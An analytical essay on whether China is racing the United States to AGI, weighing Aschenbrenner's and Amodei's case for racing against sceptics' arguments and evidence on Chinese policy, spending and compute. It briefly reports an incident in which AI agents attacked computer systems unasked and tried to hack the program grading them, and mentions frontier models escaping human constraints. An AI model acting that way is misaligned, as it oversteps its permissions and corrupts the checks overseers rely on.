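# Is China racing to AGI? The sceptics of the US–China AI race narrative and their critics

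## The case for racing China to AGI

Since 2023, many American officials, technology executives and analysts have described the United States and China as rivals in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This description combines a factual claim that both countries are trying to reach AGI first with a framing of policy as a contest the United States must win. A loose group of sceptics disputes the claim, the framing or both. They include the journalist Garrison Lovely (who writes the newsletter Obsolete), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and several specialists on Chinese policy.

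Both sides also use three other terms. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals, perhaps permanently. Export controls are government rules that stop firms from selling certain goods abroad without a licence. The controls in this debate cover the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, because training a large model takes enormous numbers of these chips and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones.

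American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a sceptical history, traces what followed. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on American facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. ChatGPT's release a month later gave the rivalry a clearer goal, as officials adopted the ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a lasting lead. In November 2024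 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### The argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its fullest form in June 2024 in a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a shorter version that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Put together, the case runs like this:

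1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. The first country to have it may gain lasting dominance.
3. China wants AGI, or will want it once its leaders see what it is worth.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.
5. So the United States must stay ahead.

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He extrapolated from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, when, by his comparison, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. Computing power for training was growing roughly threefold a year and algorithms were becoming more efficient at the same rate, which together made a tenfold gain every year. Counting also the step from chatbots to agents, he expected a second jump of the same size by 2027. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*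 explains as what others call AGI or even superintelligence. He thought it could come as early as 2026, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. School ages are a rough measure, but this part of the case has held up well. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

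The case depends much more on the claim about dominance, which Aschenbrenner makes in a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that dominance would come from the speed of progress after AGI, which could do AI research and so help build its own successors. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum gives his estimate that superintelligence would follow about a year after AGI. Billions of automated scientists would then work on weapons, making a century of military progress in less than a decade.

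Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to illustrate how much such a gap matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could confer the same superiority, and that nuclear weapons would not protect the country that was behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its launchers, and mass-produced interceptors could stop any missiles it still managed to fire. If AI improves itself fast enough, a lead of only months might be sufficient.

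The Gulf War shows that a generation's lead in fielded weapons wins wars, but not that a year's lead in AI would produce such weapons before the other side catches up. Bauschard (2026) makes roughly this point in *The Race to What?*, arguing that someone has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones into place, and that a better model does none of that by itself. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will do it. They may, but then, superhuman hacking aside, the argument depends on a rapid revolution in robotics as well as AGI.

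Aschenbrenner did not think in 2024 that Beijing was making an all-out push for AGI. He thought American companies had bet much more on AI than anyone in China, and he ranked the Chinese models of the day with those of second-tier American labs at best. His forecast of a race applies only once the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) "wakes up to AGI", which he expected it to do as it watched American AI revenues soar and trillion-dollar computing clusters go up.

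He then argued that China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. China can make chips on a 7-nanometre process, the one used for Nvidia's A100, and he reckoned that Huawei's version delivered only two to three times less performance for the money. More expensive fabrication adds much less than that to the total cost of a data centre, because fabricating the processor accounts for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and such chips account for only 50 to 60% of the data centre's cost. Electricity matters more, and in a decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has altogether. He thought Western labs' lead in algorithms might soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but that they would lose it because their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms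 or the finished model.

Events have borne out Aschenbrenner's claim about China's ability. Writing for the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes a JPMorgan analysis that placed the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both from the summer of 2026, close to the American frontier. These models don't show whether the CCP has woken up in Aschenbrenner's sense, since a company can build a very good model simply to sell it.

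Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one partly because of the CCP's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong and its surveillance of its own people, but his main worry is that its rule could become permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. A ruler with perfectly obedient robotic forces, and AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, would not need to fear a coup or a revolt. He says his argument does not depend on American values being superior. He favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. This is a good argument against anyone holding such power, as he partly concedes when he writes that anybody would find the temptation to use it hard to resist. He treats the United States differently because he hopes its constitution would hold.

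Aschenbrenner therefore concludes that the United States must lock down its labs, build its computing clusters at home and have AI companies work with the military. He calls a treaty with China "fanciful", since either side could break out of it in secret and win within months. He would offer Beijing a deal only once an American victory was certain, and he argues that a comfortable lead would leave time for safety work. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping the key chips from their rivals. The group would then offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Under this plan, states that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military.

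### Withhold the chips or sell them

Everyone in this camp wants America to win, but they don't all mean the same thing by winning. The difference is clearest in what they would do about chips.

For Amodei, winning means reaching powerful AI first, so every advanced chip that goes to China is a loss. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still urging tighter export controls in July 2026 to extend the American lead. David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, instead measures victory by market share. He says the United States has won when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view, it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for Washington to give China a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which would sell the chips, agrees and has called the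 controls "misguided". Transformer sees the same thinking in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which sought "global dominance" through wide adoption of American products.

Much of this depends on how soon AGI arrives. If it is two or three years away, China may use chips sold today to train its own AGI long before any Chinese dependence on Nvidia benefits the United States. If AGI is far off, or not a useful idea at all, then market share is what matters, and a ban mostly gives customers to Huawei. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, took the second view, dismissing the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". Sacks and Krishnan both accept the conclusion of the numbered argument above, but at least one of them rejects its first premise.

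Aschenbrenner's position is harder to classify than either side's. He praises the export controls as "incredibly prescient", but argues at some length in the same chapter that China can get by without the chips they cover.

### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which appears at first to abandon the case for racing. It argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on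 common limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The essay also contains a condition, which Bauschard calls the China clause. Democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American labs are six months ahead, they can slow down by six months before projects associated with the CCP overtake them. Amodei thinks those projects would take the risks with uncontrolled AI that American firms were trying to avoid, and that if nothing went wrong they could dominate democracies militarily. He therefore also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over three to five years, according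 to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A wider lead would allow a longer slowdown, so the chip controls and the slowdown are parts of one plan.

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, about the danger of a Chinese lead. Bessent had put it more starkly a few days earlier, when he said at an event of the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He sounded like Sacks on 15 September, when he told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI (models that anyone can download and adapt) to compete with China, but he also sounded like Amodei in citing Anthropic's Mythos model as a step towards AGI (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

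Trump drew the opposite lesson from the same premise. On 13 September he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The next day he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and argued that any slowdown would squander the lead (Basu, *I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also ruled out a moratorium, arguing that the country would lose its edge over China.

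The dispute that month was over how much ground the US would lose to China by being cautious, and hardly anyone questioned the need to stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, made the best case on the other side, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which a few months' delay in research does not erase. If Parrack is right, Amodei's condition is much less restrictive than it looks, because a lead in computing power does not shrink with each month of delay as a lead in research does.

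Supporters of racing could still favour talking to Beijing. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" at talks with China that same week. In November, Amodei was still calling for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and insisting that authoritarian states must not build AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

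### Is China racing, and should America act as if it were?

The case for racing draws much of its strength from conflating two questions: whether China's leaders and companies are now trying to reach AGI before the United States does, and whether the United States should race. The answer to the first doesn't settle the second. Someone who believes that China is racing flat out may still prefer a treaty, while someone who sees no sign of a Chinese race may want chip controls anyway, as insurance.

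Aschenbrenner is close to the second of these people. He writes that he does not know the CCP's intentions, but that the United States should "operate under the assumption" of a full Chinese effort. This precaution is reasonable only if hurrying is safe. In that case, if China never meant to race, America will have spent a lot of money and hurried for nothing, which is far better than permanent subjection to a dictatorship. But by September 2026 Amodei, who shares most of Aschenbrenner's premises, had stopped believing that hurrying was safe.

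A further difficulty is that the two answers may not stay independent. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the CCP starts taking AGI seriously because it sees America going all out for it.

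## The sceptics' case against the race claim

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Beijing was not yet making an all-out push for AGI. But in November Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission published its annual report the same day, and its top recommendation was a Manhattan Project for AGI.

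The sceptics have been answering that sentence, or others like it, ever since. They argue that there is little evidence that China is racing, that the story comes mostly from Americans who stand to gain by telling it, and that winning might not do the United States much good. Each claim could be true even if the others were false, and few sceptics press all three equally.

### The commission's evidence

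Lovely replied to Helberg the same day in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He had searched the commission's report for support for the statement and found that its 793 pages and 344 endnotes mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. The report had more on China's wish to lead the world in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions, but Lovely pointed out that a country can want both without trying to build AGI. Reuters had printed Helberg's words unchallenged in a story of about 300 words, which far more people would read than the report. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

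Lovely also doubted that the commissioners understood what they were recommending. Their recommendation defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people at all cognitive tasks, but added in the same sentence that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This conflates AGI with superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from the text when its programme had succeeded. The commissioners' report also referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, which is a company, as "a closed model".

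These mistakes are embarrassing, but a commission that gets a chatbot's name wrong can still be right about China. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, made this objection and thought picking at the errors set a bad tone. Lovely, who posts there as garrison, answered that a commission calling for an AI arms race should have had at least one person who knew the products' names read the draft. That is a fair point about how far to trust the commission, but it isn't evidence about China.

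The same reader objected, more persuasively, that Lovely offered almost no evidence of his own. Lovely had cited the State Council's 2017 plan, but the reader argued that nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then, and that if China's leaders had privately decided to race, they had probably done so recently. The reader doubted that they had, but thought an American push might well persuade them to. Lovely conceded that the plan was not the best guide to Chinese intentions and pointed to the more recent material he had also cited. He also argued that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself "pretty convincing evidence".

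The commission's silence is weak evidence against the race claim. A report's silence counts against a claim only if its writers looked for evidence and would have included any they found. By Lovely's own count, the commission barely discussed AGI outside its recommendations, so it may not have looked very hard. Lovely established only that a member of an official body made a factual claim with enormous consequences, and that the body's own report did not support it. He writes in the article that he is not asserting that China is "definitively NOT rushing to build AGI".

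He compared the episode to the missile gap. In the late 1950s defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, which helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. The missile gap is a good example of a frightening claim spreading widely without evidence, but it is an imperfect match for Helberg's claim. The Soviets really were building missiles, and the hawks were wrong only about the number. Helberg's claim is about China's intentions, which are much harder to verify than a missile count. Lovely mentions a closer parallel in passing. A week earlier OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had warned a Washington think tank of a "compute gap". Computing power can at least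 be counted, and by Parrack's count America has far more of it than China.

In another reply on LessWrong, Lovely distinguished Chinese companies from China as a country, which people often conflate. The companies may be copying American ones as fast as they can, and the American ones say openly that they are building AGI, but it does not follow that the country is racing. I think this is right, and it matters because a good Chinese chatbot is not evidence that the Chinese government has a Manhattan Project for AGI.

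However, the distinction has to apply to both countries. The United States had no government AGI project in November 2024 either, which is why the commission was asking for one, so neither country was racing if a race requires a state programme. If ambitious companies are enough, China has them too, since the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A sceptic who says that only America is racing therefore has to compare the two countries' companies and show that the Chinese ones are putting much less into AGI.

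Other writers have since flatly denied that China is racing to AGI, which Lovely avoided doing. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argue that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon. They say the real race is between American firms, which use fear of a Chinese AGI to justify it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long treated AI as a tool, asking what it can do for China's economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

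Philosophers and scholars of international relations have reached similar conclusions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, did not think a race was under way, although they saw the rhetoric moving in that direction. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Most of these writers think American behaviour could lead China to start racing.

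### Who tells the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone furthest in asking where the race claim came from. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he accepts one of the hawks' premises. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The "fiction" in his title is the story that the US and China are already racing for that advantage. He calls the story dangerous partly because telling it could start such a race.

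In April 2026 he published a second paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, with the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer. It traces how the technology industry has used the race story to get what it wanted from Washington, including export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Liu's article based on the paper supplied much of the history in the previous section. The article compares what executives said in hearings, advertisements and lobbying documents with their contracts, donations and government appointments.

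In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch". Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still found no sign of major Chinese investment in such a project.

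Defence contractors made a similar pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in January 2025 he told President Trump in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, and his company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Helberg is an adviser to Karp and a senior official in Trump's State Department.

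Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030", and finds that Anthropic and Google also appealed to international competition in their policy submissions.

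All this is good evidence that the race story is useful to the people who tell it, but not that the story is false. Their motives are a reason to give their word less weight and to check their evidence. Altman's 2017 claim rested largely on his word, so his motive greatly weakens it. Aschenbrenner's argument rests on trends and published figures that anyone can check, so it matters much less that soon after his essays appeared he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund's investments in chips and power stations are also consistent with him believing what he wrote.

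Commercial interest does not predict very well what companies say about China. Anthropic and Nvidia both talk of America winning but want opposite policies on chips. Profit does not readily explain officials' actions either. Liu traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to people such as Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and she accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

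Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, gives the chip controls an even less commercial origin in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He traces them to AI safety circles, where researchers first proposed restricting computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. In his account, this general concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of the academic and policy literature, finds that officials and policy commentators drive the "cold war" framing because they see AI, with its civilian and military uses, as vital to national security.

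The sceptics also have backers and professional interests. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. But the same foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and funded two of the think tanks that Liu lists as shaping Biden's policy. Its grants therefore don't show whether China is racing.

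The sceptics have good grounds for saying that the race narrative grew up largely in America, and that companies have used it to ask for things that have little to do with China. If they also mean that companies invented it for profit, their case is much weaker.

### "Then what?"

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist widely read in AI circles, asked in a comment on Lovely's article what the United States would do next if the hawks were right and it reached AGI first. Lovely reprinted the comment in full in Obsolete.

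Gwern starts from a report by Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's. Hsu had visited Shanghai and Beijing in 2024 and talked to investors, researchers and officials. In Gwern's summary, Hsu found that Chinese scientists avoid daring leaps but do superb follow-up work once the government sets a clear target. Nobody wanted to risk backing a billion-dollar training run without enthusiastic support from the country's top leaders, who were busy with chips, Taiwan and demographics. People felt a "quiet confidence" that China, as a fast follower (a competitor that lets others make the breakthrough and then copies it cheaply), could catch up within a few years and make most of the money, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

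If so, says Gwern, America can easily win the race, because it is the only one running. But its victory would wake China up. Beijing would see that AGI was possible, learn a good deal about how to build it, and start a crash programme that succeeded within a year or two. The United States would have that long to use its lead, and Gwern goes through what it might do:

- sabotage the Chinese programme with massive hacking attacks
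- get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs, and enforce the ban with air strikes on the Chinese mainland
- buy China off by licensing the technology to it
- do nothing, and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese AGIs arrive

The aggressive options risk war, and the peaceful ones give up the lead that was the point of racing. Asking the AGI for a better plan doesn't help if the government is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. Gwern's precedent is the original Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programmes. Once America had the bomb, the Soviet Union was bound to want one. Bombing Moscow would have preserved the American monopoly, but Washington was never going to do it.

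Aschenbrenner's answer is to offer Beijing a deal once American superiority is beyond doubt. Amadori and colleagues find similar plans among others who believe in decisive advantage, in which the leader stops rival AI projects by force or the threat of it, or presses the rivals' governments into a non-proliferation agreement. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast AI improves after AGI. If a year brings 10% growth and some good hacking tools, Gwern is right that the lead is nearly worthless. If it brings decades of military progress, the lead is worth a great deal, but only to a government that would carry out its threats. Gwern's nuclear example is a good reason to doubt that an American government would carry out such threats.

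The argument does not depend on Hsu, since an American lead of a year or two raises the same problem whether China is not racing or is merely behind. That matters because Hsu's own account differs somewhat from Gwern's version of it. When Hsu spoke of "quiet confidence" on his podcast, he said that China would get the AI training done that it needed and was "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He also mentioned national plans to build data centres, power them and make the chips for them. The people he describes sound untroubled by the American lead but still interested in AGI. Hsu was also summarising private conversations held in 2024, which are weak evidence about Chinese policy in late 2026.

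Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, doubts that a lasting lead is possible. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors would copy AGI as they have copied everything before it. America's nuclear monopoly, for example, lasted four years. By his estimate, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington steadily tightened its chip controls. He agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh that the loudest proponents of decisive advantage are AI labs and their investors, but he regards the competition with China and the security risks as real. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, his interviewer compared AI to electricity, which changed every economy without any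 country winning a race for it.

Unlike electricity, though, AI can help improve its own technology. Aschenbrenner expects a lead to grow because AI will do AI research, and the fact that gaps shrank before it did so can't rule this out. The strong Chinese models of summer 2026 are some evidence for Graylin, since AI was already helping to build its successors by then.

However, Graylin's figures are awkward for the other sceptics. A smaller gap makes an American victory worth less, but it also makes it harder to convince Washington that China isn't racing, because a fast follower three months behind may look much the same as a rival going as fast as it can.

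## What the evidence shows about China's aims

Telling whether China is a fast follower or is racing at full speed requires looking at what its leaders and companies say they want and where their money and chips go. In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, examined this evidence in a staged debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic, who does not. The anonymous writer thought the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. Twenty months later, some of the Skeptic's best arguments have weakened and others have held up well.

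### What the state has said

Besides its goal of world leadership by 2030, the State Council's 2017 plan set a target of a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). The Believer takes this as a sign that China's leaders were fully committed to AI years before ChatGPT. The Skeptic replies that they were thinking of facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, and that a much-advertised "AI megaproject" spent only $300 million, on dozens of small research projects. The Skeptic is right here, because the plan predates the first GPT model and a target for the size of an industry is very weak evidence of an aim to build AGI.

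In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for the development of 通用人工智能, the standard Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. In favour of the first reading, the Believer points out that AGI was widely discussed in the months after ChatGPT's release. The Skeptic thinks the leaders may just have meant chatbots, and has better evidence. A couple of months later, an article in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed to build data centres with just 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters about a hundred times that size.

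Sceptics also rely on the AI+ Initiative, which promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, education and other sectors and does not mention AGI. In their article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the government pushed adoption harder even after two Chinese labs, Zhipu and DeepSeek, had matched Western models in 2024. They connect this with an older goal of moving the economy away from low-cost exports.

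The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is better evidence for the hawks. It uses the same ambiguous phrase in calling on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a 2026 guest article for ChinaTalk, Qian argues that "general-purpose AI" no longer works as a translation, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately. The verb "explore" also supports the AGI reading, since by 2026 China already had plenty of general-purpose AI in the weaker sense and had no need to explore pathways to it.

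However, exploring AGI does not amount to racing to build it. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, notes that the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". She also describes how the idea is reaching China's top leaders. In April 2025, Professor Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks that AGI must be able to cope with physical surroundings and people as well as process data.

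On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Its author, Qing Yuan, writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan, the Carnegie specialist, called this the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative outlet.

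Some Chinese readers take the phrase translated as "explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". This dispute matters less than the earlier one over translation, because the same sentence refers unambiguously to a threat to human survival. The essay's authority is less clear, because some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Qiushi ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was hardly a mistake. The remedies, which the journal reprinted the same day in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), include keeping AI under human control at all times but also leaving industry room to experiment, and Qing does not ask anyone to slow down.

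A sceptic can argue that a party worried about losing control of AI has a good reason not to race. A hawk can answer, as ChinaTalk's Believer does, that nobody fears an intelligence explosion without believing one is possible. Neither argument settles whether China is racing. Amodei has warned about these dangers for years while building frontier models, so fear of AGI is compatible with pursuing it. The essay still makes it much harder to argue that people near the top of the party have never taken AGI seriously.

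### What the companies want

The companies are much less ambiguous. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called it the company's "ultimate goal" in early 2025, and in September he said it was only a step towards superintelligence.

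Wu made a commercial argument: about half of global GDP is wages, so a machine that can do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. This fits the sceptics' picture of Chinese firms chasing markets, but a company can want AGI for profit, and OpenAI's investors have much the same motive.

In 2025 the Skeptic could answer that stated ambitions were weak evidence of a race to AGI. Baidu's chief executive thought AGI was far off, and the start-up 01.AI had backed away from building its own foundation models. Liang himself complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion.

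That answer now looks outdated, at least for Zhipu (also called Z.ai). On 9 July 2026 it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion, about $4 billion, which is more than any of those start-ups had been worth the year before. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, then sent employees a letter, described in TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山* (2026), Tang's plan concentrates the company's resources for two years on tasks that take an AI days or weeks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves entirely, and safety. Zhipu has to spend the money from the share sale by the end of 2027. Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, describes the company as putting AGI ahead of quick profits.

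The interest in models that train themselves matters because hawks expect AI that improves AI to produce a lasting lead. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a five-stage plan for such recursive self-improvement, titled "The Last AI Built by Humans" (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). By November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it could weaken human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, 2026). The writer jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they want the technology without expecting the decisive advantage that makes Americans talk of a race, though Wu is an obvious exception.

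### Money and chips

In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend $52.4 billion on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its capital spending in the previous decade. The Skeptic calculates that this is about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China's AI programme, also announced in 2025, looks similar. Its 1 trillion yuan (unrelated to the 2017 industry target of the same size) comes to $28 billion a year, spread over everything from chips to robots and new materials.

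Both countries now spend far more, but the gap between them is still very large. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The nearest Chinese figure is in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), which reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years, or about $106 billion a year, to meet the industry ministry's target for computing capacity. The comparison is rough because it sets a national plan against four companies' budgets, but those companies expect to spend more in one year than the Chinese plan provides for in five.

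The evidence on chips is similar. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) calculates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the Inner Mongolian centre to stay far behind until at least 2028.

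The 10% counts only chips inside China, so it understates what Chinese companies can use. They also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and perhaps 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Some companies also buy chips on the black market. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

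Chinese models are surprisingly close to American ones, given how much less computing power China has. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity, the only skill it measured (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July the American and British governments' testing institutes had also put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind on cyber skills.

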